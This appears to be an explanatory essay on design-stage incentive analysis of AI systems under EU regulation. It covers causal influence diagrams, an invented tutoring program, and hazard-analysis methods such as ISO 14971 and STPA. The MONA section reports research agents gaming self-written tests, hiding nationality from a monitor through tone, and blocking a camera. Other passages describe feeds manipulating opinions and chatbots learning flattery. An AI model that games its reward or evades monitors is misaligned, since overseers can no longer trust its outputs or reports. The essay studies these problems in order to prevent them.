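# Could regulators require incentive analyses of AI system designs before deployment?

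## What an incentive analysis of an AI system is

An incentive analysis of an AI system is a written account, based on the system's design, of what the system could influence to raise its score. The score is whatever quantity the designers have set the system to increase, such as clicks, trading profit or a pupil's marks. An analyst examining a video recommender might conclude that it could get more clicks by shifting viewers' opinions, even though nobody at the company wants that. Researchers at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Toronto developed much of the method and offered it to designers to help them choose safe objectives. Governments already keep some dangerous products off the market until the maker has searched for ways they could hurt someone, and a system that gains by influencing people seems like a candidate for the same requirement.

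### Objectives and proxies

An objective, or reward, is the quantity that training or operation pushes a system to increase. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, a formula turns each result into a number, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that actions followed by high numbers become more frequent. Chatbot developers often get the number from users or paid raters, who mark the answers they prefer, and training pushes the model towards similar answers. A news feed may instead use a ranking score, where the software estimates how likely a user is to click on each post and puts the most likely ones at the top, so the push towards clicks continues every time someone opens the app.

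Some objectives are not written into a system's code, so an analyst can't simply copy the objective from the product specification. If a company tests two versions of its app each month and keeps whichever held users longer, the app drifts towards holding users, whatever the engineers wrote in the code. The EU's legal definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives".

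Designers rarely put what they care about into the objective, because they can't measure it, or can't measure it soon enough. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe designers who want a feed that suits each user's interests but set it to maximise clicks. Clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in the objective in place of what the designer cares about. A company can count millions of clicks within an hour, while finding out how well a feed serves someone's interests would require interviews and take months. A proxy works as long as the easiest way to raise it is to improve what it stands for, and becomes unreliable when another way is easier.

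### An invented example: the tutoring program

Suppose a school uses a tutoring program that chooses mathematics exercises for each pupil. Every Friday the program sets and marks a short quiz on the kind of work the pupil has practised, and the teacher counts the quiz marks towards the term grade. The program's reward is the pupil's quiz score plus the minutes the pupil spends using it.

The designers care about understanding, meaning whether a pupil can solve a kind of problem they have not met before. Neither half of the reward measures that, but both are sensible choices, because pupils who understand more tend to get better marks and a pupil who never opens the program learns nothing from it.

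Suppose the class is doing fractions. The program can offer a problem that makes the pupil work out why two fractions need a common denominator before anyone can add them, or it can offer twenty sums that differ only in their numbers. A pupil given the hard problem gets stuck, makes mistakes and perhaps closes the laptop. A pupil given the drill gets nineteen right, feels clever, starts another set, and does well on Friday's quiz because it contains sums of the same form. Marks go up, and so do the minutes spent on the program. In June the same pupil meets a word problem about sharing out a field and doesn't know how to start. Nobody told the program to avoid hard problems. Training made it offer easy drills more often because high reward followed them.

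### What the program would gain by influencing

An incentive analysis identifies which things the program would gain by influencing. Neither the specification nor the logs settle this. The designers' goal, to maximise quiz marks plus minutes, is in the specification, and the logs will show what the program does in practice once pupils use it.

A system has an incentive over something if its choices can affect that thing and the thing in turn affects its score. The system need not want or feel anything. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) requires that the system's choices can affect the thing, a condition that an earlier version of the theory left out. Under the earlier version, a chess program has an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, which would help the program but which it may have no way to bring about. Similarly, school holidays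 sharply reduce the tutoring program's minutes of use, but its choice of exercises can't change when the holidays fall. An incentive that meets both requirements is called an instrumental control incentive. Analysts look for these incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from the system's decisions through the things they affect to the objective.

Applied to the tutoring program, this analysis identifies several ways to get a higher reward. The program can make the pupil more familiar with the form of the quiz questions. It can improve the pupil's mood at the end of a set, since a pleased pupil starts the next one. It can also improve the pupil's understanding, which is what the designers care about. A pupil who understands fractions does better on a fractions quiz.

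The basic method can't determine which route wins. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors concede that their results do not help with comparisons such as "the relative strength of different incentives". They also concede that the analyst must already know what causes what, but say this is less of a burden than it sounds because many of the causal links follow directly from design choices. That is only partly true of the tutoring program. A designer wrote the link from quiz marks to reward, so that link is certain. The link from easy drills to weak understanding is a claim about children, and somebody has to find evidence for it.

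An incentive also does not guarantee the behaviour. Carey and colleagues describe the method as an imperfect predictor that assumes the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Everitt, Fox and colleagues list other factors that shape what a system does: limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm, and the interface between the system and its environment. A tutoring program with a short training run might never discover long sequences of drills, while a more capable successor with the same reward might find them quickly. A clean record in early trials is therefore less reassuring than it appears, and finding an incentive is a reason to test the system, not proof that anything has gone wrong.

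### Where the program stands in EU law

The tutoring program would probably be a high-risk system under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. High-risk systems are those in uses or products for which the Act sets its detailed requirements. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", at every level of education. Taken literally, this seems to include almost any adaptive tutor that tests pupils in a school.

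The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a narrower reading. Under them, this entry covers tutoring and adaptive learning software if its results feed into a grade or qualification, but not if it only gives feedback along the way. This is why the invented program's quiz marks count towards the term grade. The guidelines are not binding, though a briefing from the law firm Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), describes them as the expected benchmark for the authorities that police the market. The requirements for uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

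The Commission's distinction classifies a program by its use, not by the design that creates its incentives. If the company sells the same program for practice only, with marks that count towards nothing, the program no longer falls under this high-risk entry. Its reward is unchanged, however, and easy drills may increase that reward just as much as before. Requiring incentive analyses only for high-risk systems would therefore miss some programs with bad incentives. It would also cover some with hardly any, such as an essay marker whose only objective is to match the marks examiners gave to a fixed set of old scripts.

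### Three procedures that already exist

Hazard analysis is a structured search, before anyone uses a product, for the ways it could cause harm. Engineers do it for aircraft and chemical plants. They often start from the losses they want to avoid, work back to the conditions that could produce each one, and then decide how to prevent them. For the tutoring program, the losses might include a pupil who leaves school unable to add fractions, or a grade that misleads next year's teacher. An incentive analysis works outwards from the reward, so it can find causes that a search starting from the harms would overlook. But it misses any harm that doesn't help the system gain reward. For example, a child who spends an extra half hour on drills has half an hour less for history, and their history mark falls. The program has no incentive to influence that mark, because the mark has no effect on its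 reward.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The maker can assess some products itself, but an independent organisation has to assess others. *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that an AI system in a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on toys, machinery and medical devices, can be high-risk if the law requires an outside assessment before sale. The assessment only checks whether the product meets the legal requirements, so if none of them covers incentives, a product can pass with an incentive problem that nobody looked for.

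An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured questionnaire or report on how an automated system is expected to affect people. Typical questions are whom the system affects, how serious the effects are, whether they are reversible, and what data the system uses. A head teacher could answer most of these questions about the tutoring program without knowing what its reward is. The completed form might include the fact that the program chooses exercises for nine hundred children, but nothing about why it would choose the easy ones.

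### Why regulators look at the design stage

Changes are easier to make before launch, when nobody has yet been harmed. The news feed shows how small the change to a design can be. In the diagram that both research papers use, posts affect the user's opinions and those opinions affect clicks, so the feed has an incentive to influence opinions. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The proposed remedy changes only the reward. The system is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so it gains nothing by shifting those opinions. Making this change before launch requires revising a specification and training a second model, whereas making it afterwards means retraining a live product whose revenue forecasts assume the old click rate.

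Both papers point out that, even with this remedy, the incentive returns if the prediction model has absorbed the effect of opinions that earlier posts had already changed. Neither paper measured a real feed, so this worked example shows that the reasoning is coherent but leaves open how much a real feed gains from changing users' opinions.

An incentive analysis suits this early stage because it needs no finished model. Carey and colleagues point out that, while testers can evaluate the fairness of individual trained models, analysts can use an incentive analysis to examine whether a whole training regime is likely to produce unfair ones. This also fits the legal timing in the European Commission's draft, under which the provider (the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name) must assess the intended use before the system reaches the market, and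 a high-risk system must meet the requirements when it does.

However, an analysis done at the design stage has no logs to draw on, several arrows in its diagram are guesses, and the company may change the reward a month after filing the analysis.

### What a requirement would depend on

Whether regulators could make such an analysis a condition of sale depends on three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

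For companies to do the analysis well enough, two competent analysts given the same design should arrive at much the same list of incentives, and the list should yield a prediction that a test could confirm or refute. With the tutoring program, the analysts could easily disagree over whether drills harm understanding, and the method gives them no way to settle it.

Existing legal duties to identify risks may already require incentive analyses of AI systems. If they do not, a new duty would have to be precise enough for companies to know what an analysis must contain and for officials to identify inadequate ones.

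Requiring an incentive analysis may or may not change what companies build. The maker of the tutoring program could file a careful forty-page analysis of the easy drills and still ship the program unchanged. Its designers could also use the analysis to revise the program, removing minutes from the reward and replacing the Friday quiz with problems the pupils have never seen.

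## How to carry out the analysis at the design stage

An analyst who has a system's design, but no finished model, can work through these steps:

1. List the system's decisions, what it observes when it makes them, the things its decisions could affect, and its objective.
2. Draw an arrow from each cause to each thing it directly affects.
3. Apply graph tests to find out which incentives the design makes possible.
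4. Put numbers on the paths that the tests flag.
5. Change the design.
6. Draw the new diagram and repeat.

Everitt and colleagues supply the diagram, the tests and examples of redesign, but a company has to get the numbers in step 4 from pilots, earlier products or informed guesses.

### Drawing the diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for its objective, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node represents information the system has when it decides. Arrows may not form a loop, so if a pupil's mood affects tonight's work and that work affects tomorrow's mood, the analyst draws two mood nodes, one for each day.

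For the tutoring program, take the decision to be the rule it uses all term to choose exercises. The program observes the pupil's past marks and the cartoon animal that the pupil picked as an avatar. Its diagram then contains these chains:

- exercises → understanding → quiz mark → reward
- exercises → familiarity with the question form → quiz mark → reward
- exercises → mood → minutes of use → reward
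- school holidays → minutes of use → reward
- family income → knowledge in September → past marks → exercises
- knowledge in September → understanding
- avatar → exercises

Family income is there because some parents pay for extra lessons, which affects what a child knows when term starts.

Software can help draft the diagram. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model drafts such a diagram from its input, checks it, and refines it after interacting with its environment. The procedure is meant to make the model itself act more safely. An analyst could use the same kind of draft as a first list of variables, but someone would still have to look for missing arrows.

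### Four incentives and their tests

Everitt and colleagues define four incentives, two concerning the information that reaches the decision and two concerning the decision's influence. In the table, X is any variable in the diagram, E[U] is the expected score, and a best policy is a decision rule that maximizes E[U].

| Incentive | Formal definition | Graph test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The highest achievable E[U] is greater when the system observes X than when it doesn't | With an arrow added from X to the decision, X is still informative about a part of the objective that the decision affects, given the decision and all other observations |
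| Response incentive | Under every best policy, some forced change in X would change the decision in some circumstances | After deleting arrows from uninformative observations, a chain of arrows runs from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The highest achievable E[U] is greater when the system can also choose the rule that sets X | After deleting arrows from uninformative observations, a chain of arrows runs from X to the objective |
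| Instrumental control incentive | Under every best policy, E[U] changes if X alone takes the value that some other decision would have given it | A chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the objective |

The word "informative" in the table refers to a technical rule called d-separation. Information can travel against the arrows as well as along them, since wet ground is evidence of rain. Observing something in the middle of a chain stops information from passing through it. Family income could help the tutoring program predict quiz marks, but if the program measured pupils' earlier knowledge directly with a thorough test in September, income would add nothing. Observing a result that two unrelated causes share has the opposite effect and connects them. Understanding and lucky guessing are unrelated, but once a teacher knows that a pupil got full marks, hearing that the pupil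 guessed half the answers lowers the teacher's estimate of what the pupil understands.

Value of information shows which data a company will be tempted to collect. The avatar has none because it is unrelated to the pupil's performance. Family income may have some, so the company could raise the program's reward by buying data on parents' earnings.

A response incentive can exist for something the system never observes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this example, race affects which school a student attended and the school affects later grades, while gender affects neither. The most accurate predictor uses the school, so its predictions respond to race even though race isn't an input. They prove that every best policy is counterfactually unfair (its decision would change if the person's race were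 different) exactly when race has a response incentive. Removing the school from the inputs removes that incentive.

An analyst who tested only for value of information would clear the unfair original design and flag the fair, repaired one. Race has no value of information in the original design, because the school already provides everything race could reveal about grades. It does have value after the repair, because the predictor no longer receives the school and would be more accurate if it received race. The flag is still a useful warning, because any new input that correlates with race could make the design unfair again.

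Response incentives are sometimes desirable. A system should respond to its off switch, and a tutoring program should respond to what a pupil already knows, even though it then responds indirectly to family income.

A variable has value of control if the system would gain from setting it, whether or not it can. The school holidays are one example. An analyst should record such variables even when they carry no instrumental control incentive, because a later version of the system may be able to influence them. If next year's version can suggest homework timetables to the school, the diagram may gain an arrow from the system's decisions to one of these variables.

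The instrumental control incentive has the least intuitive definition. On the Alignment Forum, Everitt and colleagues explain it by imagining that the system makes two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects everything else. If changing the first copy changes the score, the system has an instrumental control incentive over X. A side effect on X that doesn't change the score doesn't count, however large it is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that intention, a related concept, needs the same path. A system can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its objective.

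### What a positive test means

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. Soundness means that if a test is negative, no system with that diagram has the incentive, whatever the quantities involved. Completeness means that if a test is positive, at least one system with that diagram has the incentive, so the diagram alone cannot rule it out.

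A positive result therefore means only that the incentive is possible. The particular system under review may not have it, or may have it too weakly to matter. For example, a quiz in which understanding counts for a thousandth of the mark has the same diagram as one in which it counts for nearly the whole mark.

A finding of no incentive is the stronger result, but it depends on which arrows the diagram leaves out. A company that wanted a favorable analysis of the tutoring program could omit the arrow from mood to minutes, and the diagram would no longer show an incentive to control pupils' mood. Each missing arrow is a factual claim, in this case that mood does not affect how long pupils work, and the company should have to support it. For instrumental control incentives, an unnecessary arrow can only cause a false alarm.

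### Putting numbers on the tutoring program

Suppose the reward is the quiz mark plus 0.2 for each minute of use, and the program can either drill a pupil on easy sums or challenge the pupil with hard problems. The figures here are invented.

| | Drilling | Stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz mark | 74 | 62 |
| Minutes | 35 | 25 |
| Understanding | 55 | 70 |
| Reward | 81 | 67 |

Drilling earns 14 points more than stretching. The definition of an instrumental control incentive gives a way to divide up that lead, which is to keep everything as it is under drilling except one variable, which takes the value it would have had under stretching. With minutes set to 25, drilling earns 79, so its effect on minutes is worth 2 points. With minutes back at 35 and the quiz mark set to 62, it earns 69, so its effect on the quiz mark is worth the other 12. The parts add up to 14 because this reward is a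 simple sum. They might not if the reward multiplied marks by minutes.

Removing the bonus for minutes spent on the app would not fix the program, because drilling would still score higher, 74 to 62. An engineer asked to fix the program would probably remove that bonus first, since it looks like the obvious cause.

Suppose the quiz mark is the average of the pupil's understanding and the pupil's familiarity with the form of the questions, with familiarity at 93 under drilling and 54 under stretching. If drilling produced the same understanding as stretching, the quiz mark would rise to 81.5 and the reward to 88.5, so the program has an incentive worth 7.5 points to improve understanding. If drilling produced only as much familiarity as stretching, the reward would fall by 19.5 points to 61.5. No available choice of exercises gives the pupil both, so the program chooses drilling, giving up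 the 7.5 points to get the 19.5. The graph test flags both understanding and familiarity, but the arithmetic is needed to show that the incentive to improve familiarity is larger.

Real figures would be less certain than these, but the conclusion may still hold. Stretching would beat drilling only if it produced a quiz mark above 76, instead of 62, so two analysts who disagree about whether the right figure is 58 or 68 can still agree that the reward favours drilling.

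### Changing the reward

The designers could replace the Friday quiz with an independent exam whose marks track understanding. Drilling would then earn 62 points (55 + 7) and stretching 75 (70 + 5). Drilling yields ten more minutes than stretching but fifteen fewer marks, so it would score higher again only if each minute counted for more than 1.5 points.

The incentive over minutes remains at any weight above zero, so the graph test gives the same result for a weight of 0.2, which is harmless, and a weight of 2, which brings the drills back. To remove the flag, the designers would have to take minutes out of the reward, which would also remove the incentive to get pupils to open the program.

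They also have to redraw the diagram. If the exam uses the same question forms every year, the program can drill those forms, and the diagram will again have an arrow from familiarity to the mark. An independent exam is slower and more expensive than an automatic quiz, which is presumably why the company chose the quiz.

### Blocking a single path

Sometimes designers can't solve the problem by choosing a better measure. A news company, for example, can't specify which political opinions its readers ought to hold, so it can't reward its feed for producing the right ones. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a variable "delicate" if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. They propose giving the system credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate variable.

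To do this, designers choose a default course of action and estimate how the delicate variable would develop under it. They then score every possible action as if the variable had developed that way, so that the system gains nothing by changing it. They can make the estimate by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule about how the variable usually changes, or by assuming that it keeps its present value. The news-feed remedy described earlier uses the last method, since it rewards clicks predicted from a user's original opinions.

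Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent walking to an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and pushing that person into the river costs nothing. An ordinary agent pushes and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still there, finds it worthless and walks the long way round. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, it takes the short path. (It doesn't stop to help, since nothing in the reward pays for that.)

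In the tutoring program, the designers could treat familiarity as the delicate variable and hold it at 54. Stretching then earns more than drilling, 67 against 61.5, without any change to the quiz or to the weight on minutes. But it is hard to know what mark a drilled pupil would have got with less familiarity. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify path-specific effects that run over more than one time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. For the tutor, the natural way to estimate that mark is to give pupils questions in an unfamiliar form. A company that can do that regularly might as well use those questions as the quiz.

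Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, over 100 random seeds. Training took less than 15% longer, and accuracy hardly fell. Users' preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, but they still drifted, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues concede that stability is hard to prove.

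Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a stronger example of the same weakness in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their hypothetical case, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant scored by his original preferences does best by pushing him into poetry, which changes his preferences so that he dislikes being a poet. Fixing the reward to his original preferences didn't stop the assistant from changing them. They therefore use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes the side effects that an instrumental control incentive leaves out. It would also include a good teacher's influence, so an analyst who used it would have a longer list of incentives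 to sort through.

### Short horizons with human approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the reward that comes later. Training can therefore find a plan whose first step looks harmless but brings reward ten steps later, and a designer may never think to draw that path. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reduces how far ahead training optimises. Its method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, gives an action credit only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful it looks for the future, so foresight has to come from the overseer.

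Applying the instrumental control test proves that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control the present state and reward and all later ones. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. It can still influence the approval, so it would benefit from making a bad action look good to the overseer.

In all three experiments, the researchers gave both kinds of agent the same feedback and changed only how far back training credited earlier actions for later rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them, much as the tutoring program sets the quiz that determines its own reward. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less measured reward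 but wrote better code.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from its rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten version, and the monitor caught almost none of this. For example, the agent described a Welsh teacher as having a very low debt-to-income ratio and an English teacher with identical finances as having very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped only the nationality labels, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

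The third was a small grid world, monitored by a camera, in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the released data for a neural-network version. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA, where it did what was intended 99.9% of the time.

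These results depend on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rater in the loan task with the results a frozen copy of the decision-maker got by finishing the job, the hidden signals came back. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing its outcome, which is an unusual requirement for a company that measures everything. Heath tried approval from trained classifiers, which would be cheaper than people. The best run didn't cheat, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. These were pilots of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training is the most likely explanation. Whether automated approval can work remains open.

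MONA does nothing about tricks that need only one step, such as flattering a user. It also prevents the system from learning good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised closer monitoring instead.

A short horizon can even create an incentive. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that earns reward immediately for clickbait but loses users' trust later. If it optimizes only one step ahead, it always chooses clickbait, while a longer horizon includes the effect of the lost trust. In another of their examples, turning a user into a conspiracy theorist loses 100 points at first and then gains 100 at every step, so the total is positive only over three steps or more. The tutoring program resembles the clickbait case. If it optimized only for tonight's minutes, it would drill more than ever, and a teacher approving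 each set of exercises would have to account for all the effects through June that the program ignored.

### When the diagram is wrong

The tutoring diagram above is missing two arrows, one from exercises to quiz difficulty and one from quiz difficulty to the quiz mark. The program sets the Friday quiz on the kind of work the pupil has practised, so a pupil who has done only easy sums gets a quiz of easy sums. Some of the 19.5 points credited to familiarity may therefore come from easier questions. The two effects also need different fixes. Giving every pupil a quiz of the same difficulty would remove the advantage of easier questions, but not the advantage of having seen the form of the questions before.

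No graph test could have revealed this, because the tests are applied to the arrows as drawn and don't check whether they are correct. Everitt and colleagues add that the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. For example, drills that cheer pupils up in September may bore them by November.

The finished system may also act on a different picture of the world from the analyst's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that some well-specified causal model captures the AI's picture of the world, and works out what an observer could infer about its decisions. Even on that generous assumption, the observer can only put bounds on what the AI might do. Testing the trained model is a separate task from the design-stage analysis.

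### Many decisions and several agents

Treating the program's rule for the whole term as one decision kept the tutoring diagram small. But as Everitt and colleagues note on the Alignment Forum, the analyst then can't tell which evening's choice the incentive applies to. The alternative is to study one evening and assume that the program's behaviour on all the others stays fixed, which it may not.

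Later theory has filled part of this gap. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the first test of value of information proven complete for systems that make several decisions. The test applies if the system remembers what matters from earlier decisions, and it covers facts about the environment but not the system's own past choices. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) studies systems that forget such information. It proves that one condition in an existing test is necessary, but leaves open whether the whole test is complete. A tutoring program that deletes pupils' records every term for privacy could be such a system. If the test doesn't rule out an incentive there, the analyst can't tell whether the incentive is possible or the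 test is too weak.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) presents models that analysts can assemble from parts. The models repeat over time and include how memories form. Such models would suit a product whose reward comes from one supplier and app from another. So far, the worked examples are household saving and investment problems with a single decision-maker.

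Pupils and teachers make decisions too. A pupil who discovers that closing the laptop brings easier exercises has a reason to close it, and a teacher who notices inflated quiz marks may start to ignore them. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the diagrams to several decision-makers whose strategies depend on one another. An analyst who ignores that dependence can miss an incentive. In a common design called actor-critic, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them while learning to predict the real reward. The actor's objective is the critic's score, and no arrow runs from the state of the world to that score, so the single-agent test finds no incentive to control the world. The actor still behaves as if it had one, because the critic keeps adjusting to match the real reward. According to the Alignment Forum post, *Discovering Agents* (2022) suggests that the single-agent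 test is safe when nothing else adapts to the change the analyst is imagining. Classrooms rarely meet that condition, because pupils and teachers adjust to what the system does.

### Language models with a learned reward

Unlike the tutoring program's designers, developers who train a chatbot on human preferences often have no written formula for the reward. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The arrows into that score come from whichever features of an answer the reward model learned to favor from the ratings. These presumably include accuracy, but they may also include length or a confident tone, so the analyst has to find out by experiment which features affect the score.

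Carroll and colleagues compare the standard training method to scoring a whole conversation by the person's judgement at the end, after the answer has influenced them. That rewards flattering the person, sounding authoritative and hiding inconvenient information, because each can win the rater's approval.

Whether the graph test detects this depends on how much of the process the analyst draws. The reward model is often frozen during a training run. The chatbot's answers can't change ratings that people gave last month, so no path runs through the raters' beliefs, and the test finds no incentive to influence them. The chatbot can still learn to flatter, because the frozen model was trained on ratings that favored flattery. If the company then collects ratings on the new answers and retrains the reward model, there is a path through the raters' beliefs. An analysis of a chatbot should therefore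 cover the full cycle of rating and retraining, and list separately what the frozen model rewards.

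## How to fit the analysis into a hazard analysis

An incentive analysis of the tutoring program gives the company a list of things the program would benefit from influencing, with rough figures for some of them. Someone still has to decide which of these incentives could harm a pupil, what to change, and whether the launch goes ahead. Companies in other industries make those decisions through a hazard analysis, so incentive findings naturally belong in one.

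### How medical device makers do it

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. Its European edition is a harmonised standard, so authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

*Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (2022), by van Vroonhoven of the manufacturer Philips, describes a process that starts with top management setting a policy on acceptable risk. The plan for each device turns that policy into criteria. Writing the criteria down at the start makes it harder to choose them later to suit the results. The team then records the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, and looks for ways it could cause harm, both when working normally and when faulty. It estimates how severe and how probable each harm would be. It may split the probability into the chance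 that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that the situation then leads to harm.

The standard ranks ways of reducing a risk. A design that makes the harm impossible comes first, then a protective measure such as a cover or an alarm, then a warning or training. A syringe whose plunger locks after one injection can't infect a second patient, so safety doesn't depend on somebody reading a label against reuse.

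If a risk remains unacceptable, the team looks for further controls. If no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh the risk against the medical benefit. If the benefit doesn't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its use (by excluding vulnerable patients, for example) or abandon the project. Even when each risk is acceptable on its own, the combined risk must also be acceptable, since several small risks can add up to a large one.

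Before the first sale, people with the appropriate authority sign a report stating that the team carried out the plan and that the overall remaining risk is acceptable. A supporting file links every hazard to its analysis and its controls. After launch, the company keeps collecting information and reopens the file when something new turns up. According to a vendor's guide, Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019*, auditors from notified bodies (the independent organisations that EU states authorise to assess products) look for evidence that this happens.

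The first European device laws required risk analysis only in general terms and gave little guidance on how much remaining risk was acceptable, van Vroonhoven writes. The standard has covered the whole process only since 2000. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* points out that the EU regulations are still less detailed than the standard. A duty to analyse incentives could likewise start as a short legal requirement, with the method set out in a standard.

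### Failure mode and effects analysis

ISO 14971 leaves the choice of technique to the manufacturer. Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a long-established one that works through a product part by part. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the steps:

1. List what each part, or each step of a process, has to do.
2. List the ways it could fail to do that.
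3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Describe the cause and score its likelihood from 1 to 10.
5. Describe how anyone would notice, and score that from 1 (almost certain to notice) to 10 (almost certain to miss it).
6. Multiply the three scores and deal with the highest products first.

The part of the tutoring program that marks the quiz might reject "0.5" because it accepts only "1/2". Suppose the severity is 4, the likelihood is 6 and the difficulty of noticing the fault is 3, since pupils complain. The product is 72, and an engineer can fix the fault in an afternoon.

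The easy drills are harder to enter in the table. If the engineer writes that the exercise selector's job is to choose the exercises with the highest expected reward, then offering easy drills to earn that reward doesn't count as a failure. A more thoughtful engineer might write that its job is to build understanding. Offering drills to a pupil who has mastered them is then a failure, but the engineer must enter a cause in the next column and will look for a bug that doesn't exist.

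Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* warns that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) alone does not satisfy the standard, because FMEA covers only faults and the standard also covers harm from a device in normal use.

### Harm when nothing has failed

Car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because rental cars would not drive off. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the case as an example of a problem that occurred even though no part of the car failed.

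Their handbook explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a technique for finding accidents of this kind as well as ordinary breakdowns. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or software, sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The feedback shapes the controller's picture of the process (the process model), and a decision rule (the control algorithm) determines the next command from that picture.

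The Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) traces a crash of this kind back through the control loop. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, the vibration produced a touchdown signal, and the software registered the signal as a landing. The sensors and the software both worked as specified.

According to slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, STPA covers scenarios that are unsafe even though every part is reliable. A system that maximises a bad proxy fits this category. The tutoring program, for example, is working as designed when it picks the exercises that raise its reward.

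Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others found and more, at lower cost. They are hardly neutral, and analysts presented some of those comparisons at MIT's own STPA workshops. But the case for using STPA on incentives depends on its having a place to record causes that aren't faults, not on those comparisons.

### The tutoring program in STPA

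The first step is to name the losses, meaning anything that people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. Take three:

- L1: A pupil finishes the course unable to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.
- L2: A grade misleads next year's teacher.
- L3: A pupil falls behind in another subject.

Next come the hazards. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. (ISO 14971 uses the word for any potential source of harm, so a company that combines the two needs to say which it means.) The letters in brackets connect each hazard to its losses:

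- H1: Practice has stopped adding to the pupil's understanding. [L1]
- H2: Quiz marks overstate what the pupil can do. [L1, L2]
- H3: The program is taking time that the pupil needs for other work. [L3]

Turning each hazard round gives a constraint, for example that quiz marks must not overstate what a pupil can do.

The analyst then draws the control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up. The company sets the reward and retrains the program. The program chooses exercises and sets the quiz. We assume the teacher can overrule its choices. The feedback consists of marks and minutes spent. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing this picture can expose a flaw. In this case, it shows that nobody above the pupil receives any measurement of understanding, so the teacher, who could step in, sees only excellent marks.

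In the third step the analyst takes each command and considers four ways it could create a hazard. For the command "offer a set of exercises", the results might be:

| How the command can be unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
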